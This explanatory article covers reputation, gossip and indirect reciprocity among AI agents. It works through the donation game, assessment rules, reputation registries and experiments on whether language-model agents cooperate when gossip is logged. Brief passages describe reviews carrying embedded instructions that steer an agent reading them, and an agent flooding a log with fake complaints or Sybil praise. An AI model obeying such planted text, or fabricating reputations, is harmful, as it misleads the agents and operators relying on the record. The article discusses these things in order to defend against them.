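# Public reputation and gossip among AI agents

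## Reputation and gossip among AI agents

An AI agent's reputation is what other agents believe about its past conduct and use to decide whether to help, hire or avoid it. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that acts for itself or for a person or firm. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Agents with different operators increasingly deal with each other directly, often with no earlier contact, and some systems now let them publish evaluations that later agents read. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) reports on a new blockchain network where agents pay each other tiny sums and build lasting reputations without human involvement.

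Suppose a purchasing agent needs a 60-page supplier contract translated by the evening. It finds a translation agent it has never dealt with, which asks for $40 in advance. A shared record has five entries about the translator. Three are favorable and use nearly the same words. In the fourth, a client writes that the translation came on time but lacked two clauses. The fifth mocks the translator and gives no details. The purchasing agent must decide whether to pay or look elsewhere, but it saw none of these jobs and has no direct way to tell whether the three favorable entries came from three parties or one, or whether the fifth came from a disappointed client or a competitor.

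*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names three roles in such an exchange. The actor is the agent that acts, here the translator. A witness sees the act and reports it, as each earlier client did. The audience is made up of agents that know of the act only from the report. These roles apply to a single act, so the purchasing agent is in the audience for earlier translations but becomes a witness once it receives its own.

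Gossip is a message in which one agent evaluates the conduct of another for third parties. It includes praise and dry factual notes, not only the idle and unkind talk that the everyday word suggests. A public log is a stored record of evaluations that every agent in the system can read. Words like "gossip" and "trust" here describe what agents write and how they then act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses such terms for patterns of behaviour, without claiming human-like understanding or intent.

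The tools that agents already have for dealing with strangers do not show the purchasing agent whether another party did its last job properly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of them. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to software tools. The certificates behind secure websites show who controls a domain, and decentralised identifiers establish an identity.

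### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Helping takes time or resources, so a self-interested agent needs a reason to do it. Direct reciprocity provides one when the same two agents keep meeting, because each can help the other in return for earlier help. The classic strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's previous move. This works only if the agents meet again. The purchasing agent may need just one translation this year, and the translator loses little by cheating a client it will never deal with again.

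Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a review of the human research, breaks it into two steps, in which A observes B helping C and then helps B. No two parties have to meet twice. In a large population, though, A usually won't have seen B help C and has to rely on a report. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* says that direct reciprocity relies on each individual's memories of its partners, while indirect reciprocity relies on the memories of the group. A public log gives AI agents a literal form of that group memory.

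An assessment rule turns a group's memory of an agent's acts into a reputation. For example, it turns "B refused to help C" into a judgement of B. A separate action rule determines how to treat an agent with a given reputation. The best-known assessment rule is the image score of cooperation theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Each act of helping adds one point and each refusal subtracts one, and agents then help only those with a positive score. An agent that has helped three times and refused once has a score of +2 and can expect help.

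The image score is easy to compute but rather crude. An agent loses a point for refusing to help, even when the agent it refused is a notorious cheat. Other assessment rules also take the recipient's standing into account and may count helping a known defector as bad. To apply them, a witness has to know that standing as well as the actor's choice.

### The donation game

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with a simple model called the donation game. One agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The donor cooperates by paying and defects by refusing. The standard values here are c = 1 and b = 5, which Zhu and colleagues also use. If the donor cooperates, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, for a combined gain of 4. If the donor defects, neither agent's payoff changes.

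The repeated version in Zhu and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Every agent starts with the same stock of resources.
2. In each round chance pairs the agents, one as donor and one as recipient.
3. The donor sees what both hold and chooses to cooperate or defect.
4. Where the rules allow gossip, the recipient publishes a message about the donor's choice to the whole group.
5. In the next round the two swap roles and face new partners. The same pair never meets twice.

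The last rule prevents direct reciprocity. A recipient cannot later repay or punish its donor, so any reward for cooperating must come from a third agent.

It helps to add up one turn as donor and one turn as recipient, counting both equally. The four possible totals for an agent are these:

| | The agent's own donor helps | The agent's own donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent helps when it is donor | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 |
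| The agent refuses when it is donor | 5 | 0 |

In either column, refusing yields 1 more than helping. If every agent refuses for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get if all helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and common interest.

Reputation matters because it can make the help an agent receives depend on the help it gives. If donors help only agents with a record of helping, an agent that refuses can no longer count on the payoff of 5. It then chooses between 4 for helping and 0 for refusing, so helping is the better choice. This requires the next donor to learn what the agent did, believe it and act on it. The agent must also care enough about its later turn as recipient to give up 1 now.

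People have played the same game for money. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski let Swiss students choose whether to spend 2 francs so that another student would receive 4. The students played under pseudonyms, knew that the recipient could not pay them back, and could see every earlier choice the recipient had made about giving. This differs from gossip because the students saw the record itself. In the game of Zhu and colleagues, only the recipient sees the choice, and everyone else depends on the recipient's account of it.

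The game leaves out much of ordinary business. A recipient in the game knows for certain whether 5 units arrived, but a client who orders a translation into a language they can't read doesn't know whether it is good, and may honestly praise a bad one. Real jobs also vary in quality, and the client has usually paid for them. The game isolates whether an agent will give something up today because strangers will hear about it.

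### Three ways to organise reputation

Systems for agent reputation differ mainly in who turns the evidence into a verdict.

In a centrally operated system, one party runs the platform, collects the evidence and computes a score. On Agentverse, an online marketplace for agents, every agent has a ranking score that draws on tests and real usage, according to Agentverse's *Ranking*. The evidence does not have to come from other agents. According to Agentverse's account of the method, a language-model evaluator on the platform marks an interaction as successful when the response fits the functions in the agent's own README file, so the mark records whether the agent did what it advertised. A central operator can also compare a complaint with the transaction behind it and expel cheats, but every participant has to trust the operator, including its choice of formula.

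An open register has no such gatekeeper. In principle, anyone can add entries, read them, and compute scores from them by their own method. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed such a register for blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. An open register frees agents from dependence on one company and lets them carry a good record from one marketplace to the next. However, it is also open to people who want to fake a record.

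In the remaining arrangement, agents share gossip as free text, which each agent reads for itself, and there is no official score. In ALIGN, Zhu and colleagues' experimental framework, a witness picks one of five tones, such as mocking, and writes a message of fewer than 150 words to the whole group. Unlike a number, a text can give the reason for a verdict. But two readers may draw opposite conclusions from the same text, and a longer log takes more work to read. An agent can easily read five entries about a translator, but five thousand require a summary, and whoever writes it takes over part of the central operator's job.

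Each arrangement would present the translator's five entries differently. Suppose the three admirers gave 100 points each, the client with the missing clauses gave 60, and the mocker gave 5. The average is 73 and the median is 100. If the three admirers are one party and count once, the average falls to 55. A central operator would publish one of these figures, perhaps after looking into who the admirers are. An open register would show all five ratings and let users combine them. A reader of free text might ignore the numbers and focus on the missing clauses, because they are the only specific fact in the record and probably the one that matters for a contract.

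Actual designs mix these arrangements. Project NANDA at MIT, which Reid and colleagues describe as early infrastructure, is building a registry across many institutional operators. The registry includes signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts, which come from agents' reports on one another. Reid and colleagues warn that no operator is accountable for the integrity of the resulting score.

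### How agent reputation differs from human reputation

The theory of indirect reciprocity grew out of work on people and animals, and it carries over to agents with some strain.

A person has one body and usually one name, but an operator can register a hundred agents in an afternoon and have them praise one another. Identities that one party controls but presents as independent are usually called Sybil identities. An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. A good record can also change hands, since an agent's identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can transfer. An operator can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, and the old record then describes a system that no longer runs. Even honest witnesses that run on the same model may make the same mistake about the same actor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

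An AI agent that wants to ruin a competitor's reputation can write a thousand plausible complaints cheaply and much faster than a person could. Speed also matters in honest systems, because many agents may act on a reputation before any person has looked at it. Reid and colleagues point to a feedback loop that can result, in which agents with good standing attract more business, the added business produces more reports, and those reports entrench their standing regardless of the quality of their work. The same loop occurs with shops and restaurants, but it can run much faster among agents.

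AI agents also read reviews differently from people. A person who reads a misleading review usually ends up, at worst, with a false belief. A language model takes in a review through the same channel as its instructions, so a message that appears to describe a translator may contain a sentence meant to steer the agent reading it. Reid and colleagues advise agents to treat the output of outside tools as untrusted and to strip or quarantine anything in it that looks like an instruction. Agents should treat gossip from strangers the same way. A report's tone may also sway an agent, independently of the facts it contains.

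Human gossip also fades, as people forget, move away or die. A log can keep every message for as long as someone stores it. In ALIGN, the agents' instructions state that messages stay in the log permanently. Blockchains are permanent by design, and the security considerations in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* state that on-chain pointers and hashes cannot be deleted. A client can revoke its feedback there, but Xiong and colleagues explain that the entry is only flagged, not removed. Permanence helps auditors reconstruct a fraud, but it also keeps false accusations, and true ones about faults the operator repaired long ago, available to every later reader.

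### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who builds or judges a reputation system for agents has to make a series of decisions in a rough order. If an early answer is no, there is little point in settling the later ones.

1. Decide whether reputation can make good conduct pay at all. That depends on the cost and benefit of helping, on how much agents value later payoffs, and on how likely a future partner is to hear what happened.
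2. Find out whether the agents respond to it. Real language models may cooperate when it does not pay, or ignore a log that should change their choice.
3. Choose what a report may contain. The options run from a single good-or-bad mark through numerical scores and factual statements to free text with praise, criticism and mockery.
4. Give witnesses a reason to report, and to report truthfully. In the donation game a recipient has its 5 units whatever it writes afterwards.
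5. Choose the aggregation, the method that combines many reports into one score, so that it holds up against fake identities and against groups that trade praise.
6. Set rules for messages that persist: how long they count, who may answer or withdraw them, and what happens when an agent publishes an attack. The question already arises on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
7. Decide how much weight the result should bear. A score that is good enough for a $40 translation may be a poor basis for a $40,000 order, where a test job, a deposit or a human check costs little by comparison.

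## Working out whether reputation can make cooperation pay

Before building a system, a designer can work out whether an agent that cares only about its own payoff would have a reason to protect its record. The selfish agent is a good test case because a system that works for it does not depend on goodwill, though real agents may be kinder or more careless. Zhu and colleagues analyse the donation game under four conditions. Selfish agents never help if they know which round is the last, or if only the recipient learns what the donor did. They can keep helping each other if everyone sees every act, or if recipients publish gossip, provided they care enough about later payoffs.

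These results concern subgame-perfect equilibria. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise. A set of strategies, one for each agent, is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is subgame-perfect if this holds from every point in the game onward, including points that play would never reach if all agents kept to their strategies. This extra condition rules out empty threats, such as a plan to punish cheaters that deters nobody because punishing would leave the punisher worse off than letting the cheater go.

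### Why selfish agents defect when the end is known or acts stay private

If everyone knows that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, every donor refuses in round 10, whatever the log contains, because refusing saves 1 and no one can punish it later. A donor in round 9 can predict this. A good record won't change what its next partner does, so the donor refuses too. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. Zhu and colleagues use this argument, called backward induction, to show that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if all agents see every act.

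The unravelling happens only if all agents share an end date. If agents retire at different times, an agent has no reason to help on its last turn as donor, but the others still have a reason to help it because their own records go on, so the community loses only that last act of help. An uncertain end doesn't cause unravelling either. The discount factor γ can stand for the chance that another round takes place, so γ = 0.99 can describe a game that lasts 100 rounds on average but might always continue. But a platform that announces it will wipe every record on a fixed date recreates the problem of the ten-round game.

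Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely, but only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the two never meet again. Let F be the value of the game to the donor from the next round on. Helping gives the donor −c + γF and refusing gives it γF. Since F is the same in both cases, refusing is always better by c.

This step assumes that the donor's choice cannot affect F, which is not true of every group. A recipient that got nothing might refuse its next partner, which then refuses another, until the refusals reach the agent that started them. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), and Glenn Ellison, in 1994, used this kind of contagion to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In both models, players see only their own interactions and don't know whom they are facing.

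Contagion does not help in the game of Zhu and colleagues. The game has endless rounds in which no pair meets twice, so it needs an unlimited number of players, and defection practically never spreads back to the player who started it. Contagion would be a poor basis for a real system anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study groups in which some players may never cooperate. They prove that anonymous cooperation is then impossible in large groups, under a technical assumption about how the number of such players varies. Letting players recognise each other helps little once the square root of the group's size is far above 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that means groups of well over 10,000, which is not large for software agents.

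### How patient agents must be when the record is public

If every agent sees every act, a donor's choice can affect how others treat it in the next round. For this case, Zhu and colleagues use a community-wide grim trigger, a very harsh strategy in which all donors help until someone defects, then all refuse forever.

An agent about to act as donor compares two streams of payoffs. If it refuses, it gets 0 now and 0 ever after. If it helps and goes on helping, it pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. Each round of delay multiplies the present worth of a payoff by γ, so the total is

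V = −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each cost and the benefit after it form a pair, and each pair is worth γ² times the one before. The sum is therefore

V = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

Because the denominator is positive for any γ below 1, helping is at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, that is, when **γ ≥ c/b**. The agent gives up c now to gain b one round later.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.2. For an agent with γ = 0.99, keeping a good reputation is worth 3.95/0.0199, or about 198.5. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 1.5/0.75 = 2. At γ = 0.1 it is worth about −0.5, so the agent does better by refusing from the start. Harsher punishment would not change this, because the agent can always get 0 by refusing everyone, which is more than it would get from a lifetime of mutual help.

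The threshold is higher when the benefit of help is only slightly greater than its cost. If help that costs 1 is worth only 1.25 to the recipient, agents need a γ of at least 0.8. Slow reports also raise the threshold. If a report takes effect only on the agent's second turn as recipient, three rounds after the act, the condition becomes γ³b ≥ c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.58.

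If recipients report truthfully, a gossip log contains the same facts as direct observation. Zhu and colleagues derive the same condition, γ ≥ c/b.

Zhu and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium at every γ, so meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. If no donor pays attention to the log, a good record brings no benefit, and refusing is each agent's best reply to the others. The outcome is the same if the messages are unrelated to what donors did, because a sensible donor ignores them. A designer can therefore use the inequality to rule out systems where reputation cannot sustain cooperation, but not to show that agents will cooperate in the rest, because even very patient agents will refuse if each expects the others to.

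### The punisher's problem

The community-wide trigger is very fragile. Suppose 100 agents are in 50 pairs, and 1% of attempts to help fail by accident. The chance that a whole round passes without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, so on average cooperation would end for good within three rounds.

The trigger also fails if the group relies on gossip. A recipient whose donor has just refused to help knows that an honest report would set off general defection. The recipient would then lose its own future payoffs, worth about 196.5 at γ = 0.99, so it would rather report that the donor helped.

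For gossip, Zhu and colleagues use a plan that punishes individuals. A donor helps unless the log contains a "defect" report about the recipient, in which case it refuses that recipient forever. Recipients truthfully report what their donor did. The proof compares helping and refusing for a donor with a clean record. The comparison is correct if the recipient also has a clean record, but the proof does not separately consider a clean donor that meets a recipient with a "defect" report. Working out that case from the paper's own definitions shows that the plan is not an equilibrium.

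Suppose agent M once refused a clean recipient, so the log has a "defect" report about it. A clean donor, D, now meets M. At γ = 0.99, D's options are these:

- D refuses M, as the plan requires. M truthfully reports "defect", so D now has a mark as well. D has saved 1, but every later donor will refuse it. The most it can get from here on is 0.
- D helps M, against the plan. M reports "cooperate" and D stays clean. If D goes on helping everyone it meets, every later donor helps D, and the total is (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), or about 198.5.

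D is therefore better off by about 198.5 if it helps M, the cheat, because refusing would save 1 but lose a future worth 199.5. Helping M is the better choice for any γ above c/b. But if clean donors help marked agents, a marked agent loses nothing, so the threat of a mark can't keep agents honest.

The plan has a smaller fault of the same kind. Under the plan, a marked donor must keep helping clean recipients, although nothing can clear its record, so helping only lowers its total. If D refused M and then followed the plan exactly, its total would be about −49. The proof sets a marked agent's future total at 0 whatever it does, which is true only if the agent stops helping.

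Both faults appear only after the first defection or accident, because no agent acquires a mark while everyone cooperates. They do not refute the general claim that gossip can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ c/b, but the equilibrium needs a different rule for turning reports into reputations.

### Assessment rules that excuse a justified refusal

Theorists of human cooperation ran into the same difficulty with image scoring. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others. But a donor's image score falls even when the player they refuse to help is a defector. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) cites 2001 work by Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein for the suspicion that players may therefore leave defectors unpunished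 to protect their own scores, as D might.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, but a standing strategy can. Under standing, a donor loses its good reputation only by refusing to help a recipient that has a good reputation.

Four simple assessment rules cover the main choices, and each labels the donor good or bad after every act. All four count helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad, so they differ only in how they judge a donor's treatment of bad recipients. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compared the rules in a simulated population of 100 with b/c = 5, small error rates and everyone agreeing on each member's reputation. The last column gives the average level of cooperation, where 1 means donors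 always help.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation in Pires and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |

Shunning does worst because a donor paired with a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread. Simple standing and stern judging both let D refuse M and keep its good reputation. Under stern judging, D would also lose that reputation by helping M. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection and mutation produced stern judging in their model, and they link its success to its lack of ambiguity, since exactly one choice earns a good reputation in every situation.

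A much wider search supports the same principle. When the only labels are good and bad, and rules may also consider the donor's own reputation, there are 4,096 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them in papers from 2004 and 2006 and found eight that maintain cooperation, now called the leading eight. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) notes that these eight reach full cooperation as errors become rare. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning. All eight let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation.

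Simple standing repairs the plan for gossip. D refuses M, saves 1 and stays good. M can regain good standing by helping on its next turn as donor. An agent that refuses a good recipient saves c but loses γb when its next donor refuses it, and it can then regain its standing by helping again. Refusing therefore gains it nothing if γb ≥ c, the same threshold as before. The punishment is far milder, however. At γ = 0.99 a single refusal leaves the agent worse off by 4.95 − 1 = 3.95 instead of 198.5, and an agent that fails by accident loses one benefit rather than all future ones. The recipient's report doesn't affect its own payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by being honest.

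A reputation log has to record more than the act. "D refused M" could mean that D cheated or that D justifiably punished M, and a reader can't tell which without knowing M's standing at the time. A system should store that standing with the entry, since M may have regained good standing by the time anyone reads it.

The same calculation applies when only some agents use the log. Let q be the share of donors whose choice depends on the recipient's standing. The rest always help or always refuse, whatever the recipient's record. The condition becomes qγb ≥ c. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, at least 20.2% of donors must act on the log. If fewer do, a selfish agent should stop helping, and below 20% this is true however patient it is. As more agents stop helping, the group ends in universal defection.

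Suppose a thorough check of the 60-page contract costs the translation agent $4 in computing (c), and a bad report would lose it the next job, which would earn $12 after costs (b). If every client reads the log, careful work pays when γ is at least 4/12, or about 0.33. If half of them read it, γ must be at least 0.67. If only a quarter do, the expected loss from a bad report is at most $3, so the $4 check isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

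An agent can also fail to discover an incentive that exists. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) put a single learning program into populations that followed fixed versions of simple standing or stern judging. Their method traces how an act changes the program's reputation and how that change affects later payoffs. With this method, the program reached 99% of the payoff that full cooperation would give. Standard learning methods, which had to learn the link from experience, settled on the same response to every partner, good or bad.

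### When agents disagree about who is good

These results rely on the strong assumption that all agents hold the same opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, a central authority in effect assigns each reputation and the entire population adopts it. With a public log of free text, all agents can read the same messages, but each reaches its own verdict. If two readers each misjudge 5% of messages, independently of one another, they disagree about 9.5% of them. The chance that they disagree at least once in ten messages is 63%.

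One disagreement can lead to others. Suppose D wrongly believes that recipient R is bad and refuses to cooperate with it. D sees this as justified punishment, but agents that know R is good see it as exploitation and lower their opinion of D. When they then refuse to cooperate with D, agents that still think well of D lower their opinion of them. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the punishment dilemma. Without gossip, observers find it hard to agree whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment.

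Hilbe and colleagues simulated the leading eight strategies in populations where individuals kept their own lists of who was good. Each leading-eight strategy competed with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors, and over time individuals tended to copy whichever strategies earned more. They set b to 5 and c to 1. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction, and anyone who learned of an act misread it 5% of the time.

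Followers of stern judging, the best rule in the table above, ended up assigning reputations at random, and practically none of them survived. Followers of simple standing made up only 0.5% of the population on average, because the rule counts any refusal to help a bad recipient as good, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of all three types, followers of simple standing considered 31% of the unconditional defectors good.

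The most successful strategy, with a share of 89%, was a stricter variant called consistent standing. It closes the defectors' loophole because a good donor loses its reputation by helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor must help to regain its reputation, even if its recipient is also bad. Yet average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, because a population takes a long time to recover from each disagreement and new errors occur in the meantime.

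Pires and colleagues found a similar reversal with rules extracted from language models. They gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, asked for a verdict of good or bad, and ran the resulting rules in their simulation. Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts were close to stern judging. Of the rules they compared, its rule produced the most cooperation when reputations were shared and almost none when individuals kept private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts were close to image scoring. Its rule produced only moderate cooperation, but lost much less of it when opinions became private. Both models are now old, and newer ones may judge differently. The variety among models matters more than any single result, because a market whose agents run on different models may contain several assessment rules at once. Almost all the models agreed about how to treat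 good recipients, but many disagreed about bad ones.

A designer can avoid the problem by publishing one official standing for each agent, computed from the log by a fixed rule. Stern judging and simple standing then work roughly as they do in theory, but somebody has to run the computation and the agents have to accept the result. If agents judge for themselves, image scoring gives them less to disagree about, since it ignores the recipient's reputation, but it brings back the punisher's problem. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail with private and noisy information may still sustain full cooperation if individuals share and discuss what they know. In a gossip log, agents would do this by explaining why a donor refused as well as reporting that it did.

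## Testing whether language-model agents respond to gossip

Under the conditions above, a selfish agent has a reason to protect its record, but a language model may not act on it. The model may help strangers because its training favours helpfulness, or refuse because it treats every deal as a one-off, regardless of what the log contains. The most direct test is ALIGN, in which Zhu and colleagues had language-model agents play the donation game with and without gossip.

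### How ALIGN works

Each ALIGN agent has two modules built on a language model. When the agent is the donor, its action module reads the agent's own history and the public log, then chooses to cooperate or defect. When the agent is the recipient, its gossip module reads the same material and the donor's choice, then writes a message for the log. After each turn, the agent also writes a short reflection on how to raise its payoff, which it keeps in memory.

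The prompts describe every agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. They don't instruct agents to cooperate, though the recipient's prompt suggests using the log to judge whether the donor is trustworthy. When gossip is on, the donor's prompt adds that the recipient will publish a permanent message about the donor's choice. When gossip is off, it states that nobody else will learn of the choice.

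In each run, nine agents play 36 rounds, one for each possible pair, so an agent is the donor only four times. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times per model, which gives 180 choices. Because all the agents in a run read the same log, their choices depend on one another, and it is safer to treat the data as five observations than as 180.

Each population ran on a single model. The eight models come from American and Chinese developers. Four are chat models, which answer directly. Zhu and colleagues class the other four as reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in both groups, as a chat model with its thinking mode off and as a reasoning model with it on.

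### Cooperation with and without gossip

The table gives the percentage of turns on which donors helped. The first row shows whether selfish agents can cooperate in theory. The threshold for γ is c/b = 0.2, so gossip can support cooperation when γ is 0.5 or 0.99 but not when it is 0.1. In the last column, the agents knew the game would end after round 36.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
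|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can selfish agents cooperate?* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* | *no* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |
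| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models at γ = 0.99. The columns where theory predicts no cooperation show which models respond to the incentive and which help anyway. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and o4-mini come close to the theory's predictions in every column. One of the DeepSeek model's justifications at γ = 0.5 included an estimate of about 2 for the value of cooperating, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

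GPT-4o Mini helped on nearly every turn once gossip was enabled, even when a good record could bring it almost no benefit. It responded to the presence of gossip regardless of how much it stood to gain. Other agents would find such an agent pleasant to deal with, but they could also easily exploit it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives while chat models often cooperate too much. The table supports this only loosely. Kimi-K2, a model in the reasoning group, helped on 52% of turns at γ = 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused to help every time when the game had a known end, even with its thinking mode off, and turning thinking on made a large difference only at γ = 0.1. Designers should test the particular model they plan to use, because its category is a poor guide to its behavior.

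Some of the averages also combine runs with very different outcomes. Gemini's 60% average has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With five runs, an error that large arises only if some runs ended near full cooperation and others near none. A market built on such a model might therefore settle near either extreme rather than near 60%.

When Zhu and colleagues also ran the game with a known end and no gossip, seven models never helped. They report a 23% cooperation rate for GPT-4o Mini and an average reward of 0.90 per round, but 23% cooperation in this game yields only 0.46. The model's whole row in the results table matches the one for a different game, so it is probably a copying error.

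### Separating the log from the announcement

Turning gossip on gives agents a log to read and also tells donors that someone will write about them. The log is empty in the first round, so gossip can affect donors then only through this announcement. If every agent keeps helping and recipients report truthfully, the log never contains a bad report. A cooperation rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that agents would refuse to help one that had cheated.

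Zhu and colleagues tested that separately by adding one agent that always defected and never posted. The other agents helped it less as its refusals added up. Because no pair met twice, they could learn about its earlier refusals only from the log. This is better evidence that the agents read gossip and act on it than any figure in the table.

The most useful single measure is d, the difference between how often agents help recipients with good records and how often they help recipients with bad ones. In the earlier condition, d replaces q, the share of donors that act on the log, so good conduct is worthwhile if dγb ≥ c.

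Two hypothetical populations both have b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. In the first, agents help 95% of recipients with good records and 90% of those with bad ones. The loss from a bad record is 0.05 × 0.99 × 5, or about 0.25, which is less than the 1 an agent saves by refusing to help. In the second, the rates are 80% and 20%, so the loss is 2.97. A selfish newcomer would therefore refuse to help in the first population but help in the second, even though the first has the higher cooperation rate.

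### Other games and a small market

The same model can behave differently in another game with similar incentives. In a version where both agents choose at the same time whether to help, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on again reached 100% with gossip and o4-mini reached 95%. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 94% in the donation game to 17%. In an investment game, one agent sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return. Gossip raised the average return of DeepSeek's thinking model from 0 to about 55, while Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

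The test closest to ordinary business is a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses high or low quality, and a buyer orders a customised product, orders a standard one or refuses to buy. The payoffs, seller first, are these:

| | Customised order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller always earns 1 more by providing low quality, but a buyer wants a customised product only if it expects high quality. After each sale, the buyer posts a review. With DeepSeek's thinking model, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of customised orders from 8% to 95%, and average returns more than doubled.

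Other models behaved differently than they had in the donation game. GPT-4o Mini, which had been generous in that game, chose high quality only 13% of the time with reviews. Sellers running on o4-mini chose high quality 82% of the time even without reviews, although low quality would have earned them more. Kimi-K2's sellers improved from 26% to 99% high quality, but its buyers placed customised orders only 38% of the time. The sellers' average reward fell from 1.05 to 0.76 because their good reputation brought in too little business to make up for the reward they gave up by choosing high quality.

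### What the set-up may have contributed

Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game was endless but stopped it after 36 rounds. The agents could not foresee the end, so stopping there doesn't spoil the comparison. But the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would last for hundreds of rounds, as mistaken reports and disagreements accumulate.

The wording of the prompts is a bigger concern. They told agents to maximise their long-term payoff, and most runs also included hints about how to look for an equilibrium. ALIGN therefore tests whether a model can act on a reputational incentive when it is told to pursue one. A purchasing agent told to get a contract translated by this evening may never consider how its conduct will affect its record.

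Zhu and colleagues repeated the donation game with parts of the set-up removed. The two strongest models hardly changed. Without the reflection step, however, cooperation fell from about 70% to 0 for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, but rose from 60% to 98% for Gemini. Without the equilibrium hints, it fell from 94% to 58% for Llama and rose to 91% for Gemini. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip, rather than reflection or hints, is the main driver of cooperation. That conclusion fits the results for DeepSeek's thinking model and o4-mini, but for several other models, changing the prompt mattered about as much as gossip did.

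The agents also read the entire log on every turn, which is possible with 36 messages but not with millions. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner, but this would leave out the standing of any agents the partner had refused, unless each entry stored it.

### Newer models and plain records

The models in ALIGN date from 2024 and 2025. The most similar test with newer models gave weaker results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and common interests conflict. In the reputation condition, agents met new partners each round and saw what each partner had done in up to three recent rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Agents saw records of actions instead of gossip, so no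 witness could lie or exaggerate.

They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the partner's recent actions | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with the histories of earlier partners as well | 0.23 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
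| A neutral mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on conduct | 0.80 |

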